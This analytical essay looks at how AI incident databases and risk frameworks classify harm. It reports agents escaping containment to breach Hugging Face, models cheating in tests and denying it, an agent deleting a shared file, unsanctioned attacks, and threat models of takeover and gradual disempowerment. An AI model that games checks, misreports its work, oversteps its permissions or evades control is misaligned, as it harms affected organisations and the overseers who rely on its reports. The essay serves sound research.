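The OECD's *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (2026), from 20 July, describes direct harm to property. The OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), from the next day, labels the breach an incident because it disrupted critical infrastructure. Hugging Face is a website for sharing AI models, so calling it critical infrastructure is generous, but harm to property would have been enough to label the breach an incident.

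Ten days later, the OECD's *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026) labelled the breach and similar events a hazard, on the grounds that no direct harm had occurred. In August, the OECD's *OpenAI's Codex Persistent Mode Causes Security Incident at Hugging Face* (2026) gave the same label for a similar reason, although its summary mentions that Hugging Face had to halt experiments.

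The software seems to have judged each article separately, and the August article was mainly about a new mode that lets OpenAI's coding agent work for days without supervision. So the OECD's definitions probably didn't cause the records to be split between two headings. But a researcher who counted these records would count one breach several times, under both.

The AI Incident Database avoids double counting by attaching all reports of an event to a single record. *Incident 1604* brings together 12 reports of the breach. CSET has no record of it because its staff coded nearly 300 incidents from the database between 2022 and 2024 and then stopped. CSET's framework is still easy to apply.

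| Scheme | Classification of the breach | What it keeps | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD monitor | Incident, then hazard | The kind of harm, the sort of organisation affected and the reason for the label | The fact that several records describe one event |
| CSET framework | Harm event | The harmed company, the kind of harm and its link to the agents | How severe the harm was and how far it spread |
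| AI Incident Database | Incident | Dates, sources, the models involved and the companies harmed | Severity, and the agents' attempts to pass off cheated answers |

A coder using CSET's framework faces an awkward choice between tangible harm, which outsiders can observe and verify, and intangible harm, such as stolen intellectual property or a damaged reputation. Unauthorized access to a company's data is mostly intangible, while money spent on repairs is a tangible loss. Hoffmann and Frase report that CSET's annotators disagreed more often about intangible harm. A coder may also record details such as how autonomous the system was, so the framework could record that no person directed the attack. It does not yet cover severity or spread, which Hoffmann and Frase left for a future version.

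The AI Incident Database's summary may omit the attempts to mislead the scoring system because it is meant to be short. Atherton and McGregor recommend about 500 characters and tell editors to leave out speculative motives and most later developments. These limits suit a public archive that records allegations, but they remove the detail that matters most to someone studying deception.

A coder who has only a news article often can't tell whether an agent misreported its work or the journalist misunderstood it. Better reports would help coders tell the difference. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that developers keep activity logs, system documentation and information about the tools an agent used, and give them to investigators on request.

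It also helps to record behaviour and damage separately, so that a serious breach of instructions is recorded even if it did no damage. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* presents 3,607 complaints about AI agents from public posts. It sorts them by behaviour, such as destructive actions (17.2%) and unauthorized access (6.6%), and separately grades the damage. About 41% involved no real damage, 38% a recoverable loss, and 3.4% irreversible or critical harm. The complaints are unverified, a language model sorted them, and people are more likely to post about an agent that annoyed them, so the percentages are weak evidence about agents in general.

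### Defining deception by behaviour

Some people object to calling this behaviour deception. Deceiving someone means knowing the truth and wanting them to believe something false, and it is unclear whether a language model knows or wants anything in this sense. A model that falsely reports finishing a task may only be producing the kind of report that earned high scores in training. Talk of lying could also distract from the company that designed the training.

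Developers use the word anyway. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section called "Blocker Deception".

One reply is to define the category by what a system does. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) classifies a model as cheating when it goes outside the scope of its task or takes an action that the rules explicitly prohibit. Testers can apply that definition without a theory of the model's motives. They could similarly define deception as a report that conflicts with the agent's activity log. Some of these reports would be honest mistakes. To separate those from deception, testers could check whether false reports become more common when the truth would lower the agent's score.

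In its written reasoning during AISI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about prohibited actions but then carried them out anyway, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. Claude Mythos Preview recognized the rules in its reasoning but treated its own exceptions as acceptable. The models are therefore unlikely to have simply missed the rules, although this doesn't settle whether they have motives.

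The behavioural definition is also compatible with holding people responsible. Atherton and McGregor point out that an AI system can be implicated in an incident without being solely responsible for it. The record of the Hugging Face breach lists OpenAI as the agents' developer and deployer, and as one of the companies they harmed.

However, a definition based on behaviour is better for recording events than for predicting them. An agent that cheats because a test is badly designed may stop once the test is fixed, but one that training has taught to pursue high scores by any available means may cheat elsewhere too. Both agents would get the same entry in a database, so researchers need experiments to tell them apart.

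### Cheating in controlled tests

AISI tested five leading models on cyber security tasks in July 2026. All five cheated without being prompted to, and most would not admit it when asked, according to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026). An automated monitor checked each model's reasoning and actions for cheating. AISI treats its results as lower bounds because the monitor may have missed some cases.

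Clear instructions reduce cheating by AI agents but do not eliminate it. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 cyber security tasks under three sets of instructions, for a total of 1,518 runs. With no warning against cheating, models passed 41.5% of tasks on average but solved only 26.1% legitimately. The strictest instructions listed forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. They reduced the tendency to cheat from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still passed some tasks by cheating. For four models, a warning made cheating more common.

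Reward hacking, or cheating to satisfy an automated check, can also spread between agents. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments on 20,111 agents built on six leading models. In the first round, when agents had no teammates' work to copy, 33% cheated, compared with 94% of agents that saw a teammate's cheat succeed. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% of agents still cheated.

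The habit of cheating also carried over to a new problem. Of the agents that had earlier seen a successful cheat, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. This result is a reason to be cautious about tests of single agents, since the agents that breached Hugging Face had worked together.

Security tasks may encourage cheating because they reward models for finding ways around obstacles. The security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the test's 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with each variant repeated five times. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams deleted a large file another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

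Gray Swan measures the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged across the scenarios. It keeps its test items private so that developers can't train on them. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash most, in 62.8%. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, and 50.9% for Grok 4.7. Some of the most capable models had the lowest rates, which suggests that agents can be capable without cheating often.

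A low rate of misbehavior on ordinary tasks may not carry over to others. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that, in simulated security evaluations, an earlier Astra model carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than two of OpenAI's older models. The simulations put no real computers at risk. AISI had switched off the filters meant to block such activity, so the results show what the model attempted but not what it could have done after release.

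### From cheating to catastrophe

Gray Swan lists its cheating test under "loss of control", which it counts as a catastrophic risk along with chemical weapons, biological weapons and harmful manipulation. It puts bias and data protection under "general risks". An agent that deletes a colleague's file is therefore in the same category as a biological weapon, while even widespread discrimination is classed as a general risk.

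Cawley (2026) gives the usual justification in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, which is that a model that cheats when little is at stake may also cheat when the stakes are higher. Some experiments support this. InternetUA describes research by Anthropic in August 2026 in which models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved more seriously. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) reports that contaminating 1–5% of the training data was enough to cause dishonesty across different subjects. AISI also warns that cheating could have worse consequences as models become more capable, even if they cheat no more often, because they may find methods that are more harmful and harder to detect.

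These results are still far from a catastrophe. The *International AI Safety Report*, quoted by Barrett and colleagues, defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". In the July breach, the agents operated outside anyone's control for a few days, but Hugging Face contained the breach. The agents were also trying to score well on a test that OpenAI had set them. That is alarming, but it doesn't show that they would seek power or resist shutdown for any other purpose.

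The percentages are also a poor measure of the danger. A cheating rate counts a deleted file and a break-in equally. If an agent cheated in 0.8% of a million real tasks, it would cheat 8,000 times, and nearly all of those cases would probably be trivial. A catastrophe might require only one case, of a kind so rare that a test of 25 scenarios would almost certainly miss it.

The tests are good evidence that developers can't yet reliably train agents to follow rules, which is one condition of catastrophic loss of control. They provide much less evidence about the other conditions, which are that an uncontrolled agent could do enormous damage and that people and institutions would fail to stop it in time.

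### Tracing how control fails

Safety engineers use System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to study how such conditions combine. The method builds on Leveson's view of accidents as losses of control, and Chin recommends it for risks in which small faults interact and build on each other. An analyst could begin to apply it to a test like OpenAI's as follows.

| Stage | What the analyst does | Possible entry for a test of cyber agents |
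|---|---|---|
| Losses | Lists the outcomes to prevent | Another company loses data or has to halt its work |
| Hazards | Identifies states of the system that could lead to those losses | Agents can act on computers outside the test |
| Control structure | Maps who controls what, and what feedback they receive | Staff start and stop the agents, and monitoring software reports to staff |
| Unsafe control actions | Looks for actions that are missing, unnecessary, badly timed or of the wrong length | Staff stop the test two days too late |
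| Causal scenarios | Asks why each unsafe action might happen | An alert reaches nobody with the authority to stop the test |

The method suits deceptive agents because it doesn't depend on the agent's motives. The analyst can treat an agent that misreports its work as a source of false feedback and ask how else the people in charge could learn the truth. Each scenario also suggests a remedy, such as giving the night shift authority to stop a test. Barrett and colleagues expect actions taken at the wrong time or for the wrong length of time to be especially hard to prevent, because AI systems can act much faster than the people controlling them.

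Barrett and colleagues applied STPA to loss of control in December 2025. They went through each part of a simple control structure, asked how an advanced AI system might cause it to fail, and produced a table of prompts for other analysts. One prompt, about the use of a kill switch, describes a system whose goals differ from those its designers intended, and which obeys commands only when they don't interfere with its own goals. Another describes operators who lack adequate safety rules because AI has developed faster than regulation.

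An engineer responsible for a particular system can read the table from hazard to cause, while a policymaker can read it from a feature of AI to its possible effects and look for places to intervene.

In the paper's one worked example, a national intelligence agency uses AI agents to monitor chats. Barrett and colleagues look for scenarios in the controller, the means of carrying out its commands, the process it controls and the sensors that provide feedback. The example shows how to use the prompts, but an analysis on paper can't show that they would prevent an accident. Barrett and colleagues cite earlier work by Mylius, who found that STPA can identify causes that less structured methods may miss, but they did not compare their prompts with another method. They do not claim that the prompts cover every route to loss of control.

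Their version is also narrower than STPA as a whole. It assumes that people control a process containing AI, and it covers the system only while it is operating. It excludes agents that collude, AI systems that act as controllers, and most of the managers and regulators above the people controlling the process. It therefore leaves out two important features of the Hugging Face breach: many agents worked together, and the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI's executives had ignored two employees who raised security concerns months earlier. A fuller analysis could include both, since STPA allows for several layers of control.

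Barrett and colleagues also consider using STPA for AI systems far more capable than people. They point out that engineers have used it where a weaker intelligence controls a stronger one, as when a chief executive runs an organisation of thousands. But employees mostly think at the same speed as their chief executive, and an AI system might deceive people on a much larger scale than any employee could. If nobody could control such a system, no control structure would work. Barrett and colleagues reply that the analysis could still be worthwhile if it persuaded designers not to build the system.

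In STPA, the analyst also decides which losses matter most. The losses can be anything from the theft of a company's data to human extinction, and the analyst traces the causes of each in the same way.

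## Grading loss of control by severity, breadth and irreversibility

An engineer using STPA can list both a stolen database and human extinction as losses to prevent, but the list will not show which is worse. Harm taxonomies have the same gap because a harm type describes the kind of damage, not the amount. Narrower types would not solve this, since burns to one person and burns to a million people would still belong to the same type.

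To separate them, an analyst also has to record the harm's severity, breadth and irreversibility, which vary independently. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie et al., 2026) describes a coding agent at AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, that was given a routine bug to fix in December 2025. It deleted and rebuilt the live system instead, causing a 13-hour outage. An outage like that can inconvenience many people, but it is mild for most of them and ends when service returns. A chatbot whose dosing advice kills one child causes the most severe and permanent harm, but to very few people. The European Code lists irreversibility among the signs of a systemic risk but gives no scale for it, and the MIT repository has no field for severity.

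### Bostrom's grid

Philosophers who study human extinction needed such a scale before most AI researchers did. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) describes the magnitude of a risk by its scope (how many people are at risk), intensity (how badly it would affect each person) and probability. Combining scope and intensity gives six kinds of risk.

| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | A stolen car | A fatal car crash |
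| Local | A recession in one country | Genocide |
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | Existential risk |

Bostrom grades risks by scope, which means breadth, and by intensity, which combines severity with irreversibility. A terminal outcome kills people or permanently cripples their chances of living as they hope to, so he counts a life sentence in prison as terminal for the prisoner. Humanity could recover from a world war fought with conventional weapons, so the war would be endurable for humanity as a whole, though terminal for many individuals and persecuted groups. An existential risk threatens to annihilate intelligent life from Earth, or to curtail its potential drastically and permanently. One of Bostrom's examples is a superintelligent AI with badly chosen goals that is asked to solve a mathematical problem and turns the whole solar system into a calculating device to do so.

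The grid separates extinction from a stolen car, but each cell covers a wide range of harms. A pandemic that killed 100 million people around the world would share a cell with the thinning of the ozone layer, since humanity would recover from both. The grid also gives no way to decide whether a local genocide is worse than a global recession. A later version added a "transgenerational" level of scope, and IEET's *A New Typology of Risks* objects that this mixes space with time. The objection seems right, because a harm such as contaminated land can affect a single valley for generations.

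### How a local failure spreads

Bostrom's grid describes how large a disaster is, but not how it grows to that size. *Classifying global catastrophic risks* (Avin, Wintle and colleagues, 2018) classifies each scenario by the critical systems it would damage, the mechanism that would spread the damage around the world, and the failures of prevention or mitigation that would allow it. A system is critical if disturbing it beyond some limit could significantly reduce humanity's ability to survive in its current form. Examples range from the cells of the body to food supply, health care and utilities.

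In one of their scenarios, people lack the technology to deflect an asteroid, and its impact throws up dust that spreads around the planet and blocks sunlight long enough to ruin the food supply. A regional crop failure falls far short of a global catastrophe because nothing spreads it. Breadth therefore depends on means of spread that people can study and sometimes control, such as the airports that carry a pandemic or the networks that carry a computer worm.

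Avin and colleagues place eight scenarios, including nuclear war, a bioengineered pathogen and weaponised AI, in a table of systems and spread mechanisms. The table helps set priorities. For example, asteroids, huge volcanic eruptions and nuclear war could all block sunlight, so a way to produce food with little sun would help against all three. Avin and colleagues leave failures of prevention out of the table because these divide each scenario into many smaller ones. A pandemic that starts because a government underfunded veterinary surveillance calls for a different policy from one that starts with a laboratory leak.

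An analyst could classify an uncontrolled AI agent in the same way. The critical system might be the electricity supply, the spread mechanism might be the agent copying itself between data centres, and the failure of mitigation might be that the grid operator can no longer run the network by hand. Restoring that ability would also protect the grid against human hackers. However, the classification does not rank scenarios by severity, since every scenario in it is already a global catastrophe.

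### Three degrees of loss of control

People who write about loss of control disagree on whether it has to be a catastrophe. In their *Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, compare two leading definitions. The European Code refers to people losing the ability to "reliably direct" a model. Read literally, that covers a case in which OpenAI's agent Operator bought something without permission when its user had only asked for the cheapest option. The *International AI Safety Report*'s definition does not, because it requires that there be no clear path to regaining control. Stix and colleagues propose three degrees of loss of control instead of a single definition.

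| Degree | Meaning | Economic damage | Scenarios found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Some harm or inconvenience, fairly easy to contain | Below $1.4 billion | 0 |
| Bounded loss of control | Great damage, difficult but possible to contain | From $1.4 billion up to an existential catastrophe | 8 |
| Strict loss of control | Maximal and permanent damage, such as extinction | Existential catastrophe | 4 |

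To build the scale, the team searched 130 works for detailed stories or detailed causal arguments. Forty scenarios fitted at least one of four definitions of loss of control, but only 12 were concrete enough for the team to estimate the economic damage. For six of these, it found published estimates for similar disasters, and for the other six it made its own rough calculations. Four of the 12 scenarios end in human extinction, two in engineered pandemics and two in the disruption of critical infrastructure. The other four involve war, a cyber attack, economic disruption and the manipulation of people.

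Stix and colleagues then placed the scenarios on two axes, severity and persistence. Severity combines how many people an event affects with how badly it affects them. Persistence is how hard it is to stop both the AI system's further actions and the damage it has already set in motion. They compare stopping the harm to stopping a row of dominoes as it falls, without standing the fallen ones back up, so persistence is different from irreversibility. If a chatbot's bad advice kills someone and the developer switches the chatbot off the same day, persistence is low even though the death is permanent.

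Each axis runs from 0 to 100 on a logarithmic scale, with $1 of damage at 0 and $550 trillion at 100. The least damaging of the 12 scenarios, at about $30 billion, would score 71. It would sit only 29 points below the top of the scale, but those points represent an 18,000-fold difference in damage.

The lower boundary comes from a 2011 US government assessment of threats to the country, which counted a cyber attack on data as a national-level event if it caused at least $1 billion in losses. Stix and colleagues adjusted that figure for inflation. They could have defended a much lower boundary, since the assessment's threshold for earthquakes and floods was only $100 million.

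A more serious problem is that the graph uses the same economic estimate for both axes. Scenarios rarely contain enough detail to estimate persistence separately, according to the paper, which treats the two measures as roughly equivalent in these cases. Every scenario therefore lies on the diagonal, and the second axis adds no information. The graph could not show the cases in which a separate measure of persistence would be most useful, such as an agent that does little damage but that nobody can remove, or a disaster that kills thousands and is over in a minute.

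Money is also a strange measure of mass death. The top of the scale is about $69,000 per living person, and few people would accept that as the value of a life. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that economic impact may not be the best proxy and suggest that later researchers could use health or well-being.

Because they found no scenarios below $1.4 billion, Stix and colleagues conclude that the term "loss of control" should not cover anything AI has done so far. That inference is weak, because people who write about AI catastrophes have little reason to describe small events such as a deleted database. Reserving the term for large events may still be sensible if it prevents false alarms. Small events need recording either way, since Stix and colleagues accept that some may be early warnings of larger ones.

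The middle degree partly recreates the original problem, because damage within it can vary by a factor of almost 400,000. An expensive cyber attack and a devastating war get the same label. Stix and colleagues expect further research to divide it more finely.

Their practical advice, such as giving an AI system only the permissions its task requires, does not depend on the degree. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) bases the response on the grade. It divides events in which regaining control would be extremely costly but possible into three classes. In the lowest class, automatic switches shut down the system or staff isolate it. In the middle class, authorities shut down networks or cut off computing power. In the highest, they shut down electricity and industry, accepting catastrophic damage to prevent an existential catastrophe. A mistake in grading could therefore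 itself cause a disaster.

Gruetzemacher has no response plan for cases in which regaining control is impossible, because nothing could be done by then. Gruetzemacher instead advises preparing so that fewer cases are impossible, for example by giving people a physical way to shut down power plants quickly. On this view, irreversibility depends partly on how well a society has prepared.

### Seven dimensions without a measure of size

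Chin uses more dimensions than Stix and colleagues, and for a different purpose. The table applies them to weapons of mass destruction and to sudden loss of control, in which a single AI system rapidly becomes superintelligent and takes over.

| Dimension | What it describes | Sudden loss of control | Weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | Whether someone means to cause harm | Variable | Intentional |
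| Competency | Whether the AI succeeds at something unwanted or fails at something wanted | Competent | Competent |
| Entity | Whether people, AI or both cause the harm | AI | Humans |
| Polarity | Whether one agent or several interacting agents cause it | Single-agent | Single-agent |
| Linearity | Whether it follows a direct chain or involves feedback and cascades | Linear | Linear |
| Reach | Whether it stays with those involved or spills over to others | Internalized | Internalized |
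| Order | Whether it is a direct effect or a consequence of an earlier one | First-order | First-order |

Chin attaches remedies to these attributes. For example, an unintentional risk calls for analysis of past failures, and a multi-agent risk calls for a map of how the agents interact. The dimensions help people decide what to do, but none measures magnitude, and Chin doesn't assign the risks a severity or probability. A scam that uses a chatbot-written email to steal $50 from one victim has the same profile as a biological attack. Both are intentional, competent, human-caused, single-agent, linear, internalized and first-order.

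Chin also traces a pathway for each risk. For sudden loss of control, the hazard is a superintelligent AI system that its developers deploy although its goals differ from theirs. The system then creates biological weapons and builds drones, and the consequence is human extinction. People could do little once the system had begun to act, so most of Chin's remedies apply at the start of the pathway, such as halting development as models approach a dangerous level of automated research.

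The pathway comes from a work of fiction, and Chin concedes that some readers will find it unrealistic. Chin compares it to the 1973 coup in Chile, in which the armed forces overthrew an elected government that could do little to stop them. The comparison is useful for thinking about irreversibility because Chileans recovered their democracy after 17 years of dictatorship, but the deaths the regime caused were permanent.

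The largest gap in the pathway is between the weapons and extinction. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out that people live in many places and could adapt, so an argument for extinction has to explain why intervention, survival and recovery would all fail. Evidence for one step does not support the others. They distinguish extinction from two other permanent outcomes: the unrecoverable collapse of civilization and the loss of human influence over its future. A disaster that causes none of the three is recoverable in their sense, though it may still be terrible.

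### What ten quiet years would show

All these scales describe how bad an event would be if it happened. Comparing the event with everyday harms also requires its probability, and incident records are a poor source of probabilities for rare events. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) assigns a severity weight to each recorded incident involving self-driving vehicles. About 96% of the incidents were negligible or minor and only three were "substantial", so the weights barely distinguished one incident from another.

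A list of harms based on past incidents can leave out a much larger risk. Suppose an AI disaster has a 0.1% chance of happening in any year and would kill 10 million people, for an expected toll (probability multiplied by deaths) of 10,000 deaths a year. Suppose also that a common fault in medical chatbots kills 100 people every year. The disaster's expected toll is 100 times higher, but the chance of getting through ten years without one is 0.999^10, or about 99%. After ten years, the record would contain 1,000 deaths from the chatbot fault and, almost certainly, no disaster, so a list based on it would include only the chatbot fault.

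The empty record would also be very weak evidence that the disaster could not happen, since the record would be empty 99% of the time with this disaster, compared with 100% of the time with an impossible one. People would have to wait about 693 years for an even chance of seeing one. The problem is worse for AI because the calculation assumes a constant probability, and years when no model could cause the disaster are little guide to years when one can.

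In practice, nobody would know that the probability was 0.1%. Suppose it could be 100 times lower or 100 times higher.

| Yearly probability | Expected deaths a year | Chance of ten years with no disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 100 | 99.99% |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 99% |
| 10% | 1,000,000 | 35% |

On average, the disaster is no worse than the chatbot fault at the lowest probability, but 10,000 times worse at the highest. Ten years without such a disaster are some evidence against the highest probability but hardly help to choose between the other two.

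An analyst might start by treating the three figures as equally likely, which gives an average of about 337,000 deaths a year. After ten years without a disaster, the analyst should give less weight to the 10% figure, and the average falls to about 153,000. But 97% of that total still comes from the 10% figure, so the result depends almost entirely on how much weight the analyst gives to the highest guess. A ranking by expected deaths may therefore put the disaster at the top because of a guess, while a list built from records leaves it out.

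### Objections and replies

Critics can fairly object that such probabilities are invented. *Global Catastrophic and Existential Risks* notes that several writers have given different numerical estimates of the chance of human extinction, and Bostrom accepts that the estimates are subjective. Before the first atomic test, some people worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. This turned out to be physically impossible, but Bostrom still counts it as having been an existential risk at the time, because people had to act on what they knew. This is a good defence of acting under uncertainty, but it does not make a guess accurate, and readers can easily mistake a figure such as 0.1% for a measurement.

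One reply is to estimate the probability of each step towards a disaster instead of the disaster itself. If a disaster required three independent failures in the same year, each with a 10% chance, its probability that year would be 0.1%. A ten-year record would have about a 65% chance of containing a given one of those failures, so researchers would probably have cases to count. Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the failures are independent, and an underfunded safety team could cause all three. Sienicki and Sienicki examine the steps without estimating the probability of extinction.

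Another reply is to rank harms without using probabilities. *Global Catastrophic and Existential Risks* draws on an earlier proposal to classify extinction risks by how urgently people need to prevent them. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) grades AI agents' actions on an ordinal scale, which shows their order but not the distance between them. An action's grade depends on whether anyone can reverse it, whether it affects anything beyond the user's own files, and whether it gives another party lasting access. At the top level, an agent completes at least two harmful actions of increasing severity, such as stealing data and then deleting it. Testers could use such a scale to distinguish a deleted file from a break-in, whereas a simple cheating rate counts both equally. They could not add the levels together or conclude that level six is twice as bad as level three.

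Thresholds also avoid false precision, since an assessor only has to decide whether a plausible scenario crosses one. But judging what counts as plausible still requires a rough estimate of probability.

Even if the probabilities were sound, very large stakes could outweigh harms that are certain. Greaves observes in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that even a tiny reduction in the probability of an existential catastrophe could plausibly have very high expected value. With eight billion people alive, cutting the risk of extinction by one in a million counts as saving 8,000 lives, not including future generations. It would therefore rank above a programme certain to save 1,000 people from bad medical advice, although nobody could check whether the risk had really fallen. Bostrom calls the worst past disasters tragic for the people affected, but writes that for humankind as a whole even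 these are "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". Someone wrongly refused benefits by an algorithm would have good reason to fear a ranking made from that perspective.

Separate thresholds reduce this danger. A regulator could set one limit on fatal medical errors and another on dangerous capabilities, and bar companies from offsetting a breach of one by doing better on the other. This protects people from certain harms, but the regulator would still have to decide how to divide a fixed budget between the two.

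The people who grade a harm's severity are rarely the ones who would suffer it. The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026), voluntary guidance on AI and human rights, asks assessors to consider how serious a harm is, how many people it affects and for how long, and whether they can be restored to their earlier situation. It suggests taking account of grave harms to a few people as well as mild harms to many, and recommends involving those affected where appropriate. Those affected may know best whether a harm is reversible. For example, a person with savings may recover from a month without benefits, but a person without savings could lose their home.

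Consultation is limited for catastrophes because nobody has lived through an AI takeover and future generations cannot answer questions, but it can still improve plans for responding to a catastrophe. Gruetzemacher warns that shutting down the power supply could cut off life-support equipment. People who use ventilators at home know how long the batteries last, and officials would need to know that before classing a two-day power cut as reversible.

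## Gradual loss of human control through everyday harms

Severity scales grade one event at a time, but a society could also lose its ability to recover or govern itself through many smaller harms, none of them catastrophic on its own. This is the best argument that harm taxonomies can represent catastrophic risk, because they already list most of these smaller harms, such as manipulation, job loss and surveillance.

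In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who helped write DeepMind's 2021 taxonomy, distinguishes two ways AI might cause an existential catastrophe. On the "decisive" hypothesis, the catastrophe is an abrupt, enormous event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system. On the "accumulative" hypothesis, smaller disruptions build up and weaken society until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse. She compares this to climate change, where each emission seems minor but the total may do irreversible damage.

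The two hypotheses differ in speed and in how the damage starts and spreads. In a decisive catastrophe, one system starts the damage and reaches almost every part of society, and nothing can contain it. In an accumulative catastrophe, many AI systems, none of which has to be superintelligent, each damage some part of society, and the damage spreads because those parts depend on one another.

### A perfect storm in 2040

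Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative hypothesis with an imagined world in 2040, when AI runs much of daily life. She calls the scenario the "perfect storm MISTER", after the initials of its harms.

| Harm | What happens | What makes it worse |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | AI systems spread fake videos and propaganda tailored to each person | Each success leaves people easier to manipulate again |
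| Insecurity | Criminals break into household devices, and fake messages convincingly imitate people's friends | Hackers link the devices into networks that can attack power grids |
| Surveillance and erosion of trust | Governments watch the public so closely that people censor themselves | Citizens resist, and governments respond with more surveillance |
| Economic destabilization | Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs, and the richest 0.1% control over 70% of global wealth | Automated trading systems react to one another and amplify swings in the market |
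| Rights infringement | Companies and governments collect data constantly and profile people in discriminatory ways | People stop voicing dissent, which weakens democratic debate |

Society is still functioning when an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity across three continents. Already unstable financial markets collapse, and people riot as services fail. Years of manipulation have left the public too divided and distrustful to cooperate in restoring order. AI systems in hospitals and communication networks make more errors in the turmoil, which disrupts services further. Governments are too busy with crises at home to coordinate a response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

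The harms in the table only partly explain the catastrophe in this scenario. A simultaneous attack on the power grids of three continents would be a disaster even in a healthy society, and companies with extreme-risk frameworks already test whether AI models can help with cyber attacks. Kasirzadeh's "insecurity" also includes laboratories that use AI to develop deadlier pathogens. The scenario is more convincing as an account of how everyday harms could make a survivable disaster unrecoverable.

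Even that last step is uncertain. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilizations have collapsed without ending humanity, and replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, as the spread of COVID-19 showed. The pandemic is good evidence that a local crisis can quickly become global, but weaker evidence that the world could not recover, since economies and supply chains have mostly recovered.

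### Institutions that no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a route to catastrophe that needs no trigger such as a blackout. It argues that economies, cultures and governments serve people as well as they do partly because people deliberately steer them, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. These institutions also depend on people's labour and cooperation, which gives them a reason to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and content. If AI can replace that labour and cooperation, this reason weakens, and votes and strikes may lose much of their force too.

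Most people can buy things like coffee because someone pays them to work. Kulveit and colleagues note that about 60% of US economic output has gone to pay for labour for over a century. If AI did most of the work, that money would go elsewhere, and businesses would have less reason to make what ordinary people want. A company that insisted on human oversight might lose customers to a faster competitor that didn't. People would also be less willing to train for jobs they expected AI to take, which would make them easier to replace.

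Beliefs and customs have depended on people to spread them, so a belief that destroyed its own community tended to disappear too. AI systems that write, recommend and respond to one another's material could keep spreading such a belief however much it harmed people.

Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. Kulveit and colleagues compare a future state funded by taxes on AI companies to today's "rentier states", which are funded largely by oil and can be less responsive to their citizens. The precedent is imperfect because Norway earns a great deal from oil and is still a democracy, although it was one before it found oil and it still taxes its citizens. An AI-powered state could also depend on its citizens less than an oil state does, since an oil state still needs human police to put down a protest.

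Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever but have a shrinking share of influence over what happens. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs, perhaps because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. Kulveit and colleagues would consider even relative disempowerment an existential catastrophe if it were permanent, since humanity could no longer direct its own future.

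A healthy institution may not correct a failing one, and its attempts to do so can create new harms. Suppose a government pays an income to everyone who has lost their job to AI. This relieves poverty but makes political harm more likely, because those people depend on the government for food and rent, while it no longer depends on them for taxes. Companies that profit from automation can also spend some of that money on lobbying and advertising for more automation.

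Humans could gradually lose control even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked and every owner had a sensible reason for using it. In that case, a developer who tested the systems for deception or resistance to shutdown would find nothing wrong.

### Evidence from everyday conversations

Research on chatbot users gives some evidence about the early stages. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude. The team included Anthropic staff and two of the researchers behind *Gradual Disempowerment*. They looked for conversations that could lead users to form false beliefs, make value judgements that were not really their own, or act in ways that did not fit their values. The most common severe risk, that of false beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. Some users sent personal messages that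 the AI had drafted and later regretted it, making comments such as "it wasn't me".

In a separate set of conversations with user feedback, moderate or severe cases seemed to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025, though this may reflect a change in who gave feedback. Users also approved of these cases more often than average, which could create a feedback loop if developers train models on such ratings.

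The study is useful because it measures a familiar harm, loss of agency, on a large scale. It does not measure whether companies or governments need people less. Sharma and colleagues suggest a possible link between the two, but did not test it. Teams of people and AI might outcompete people working alone, even if the teams' work no longer reflected the values of their human members.

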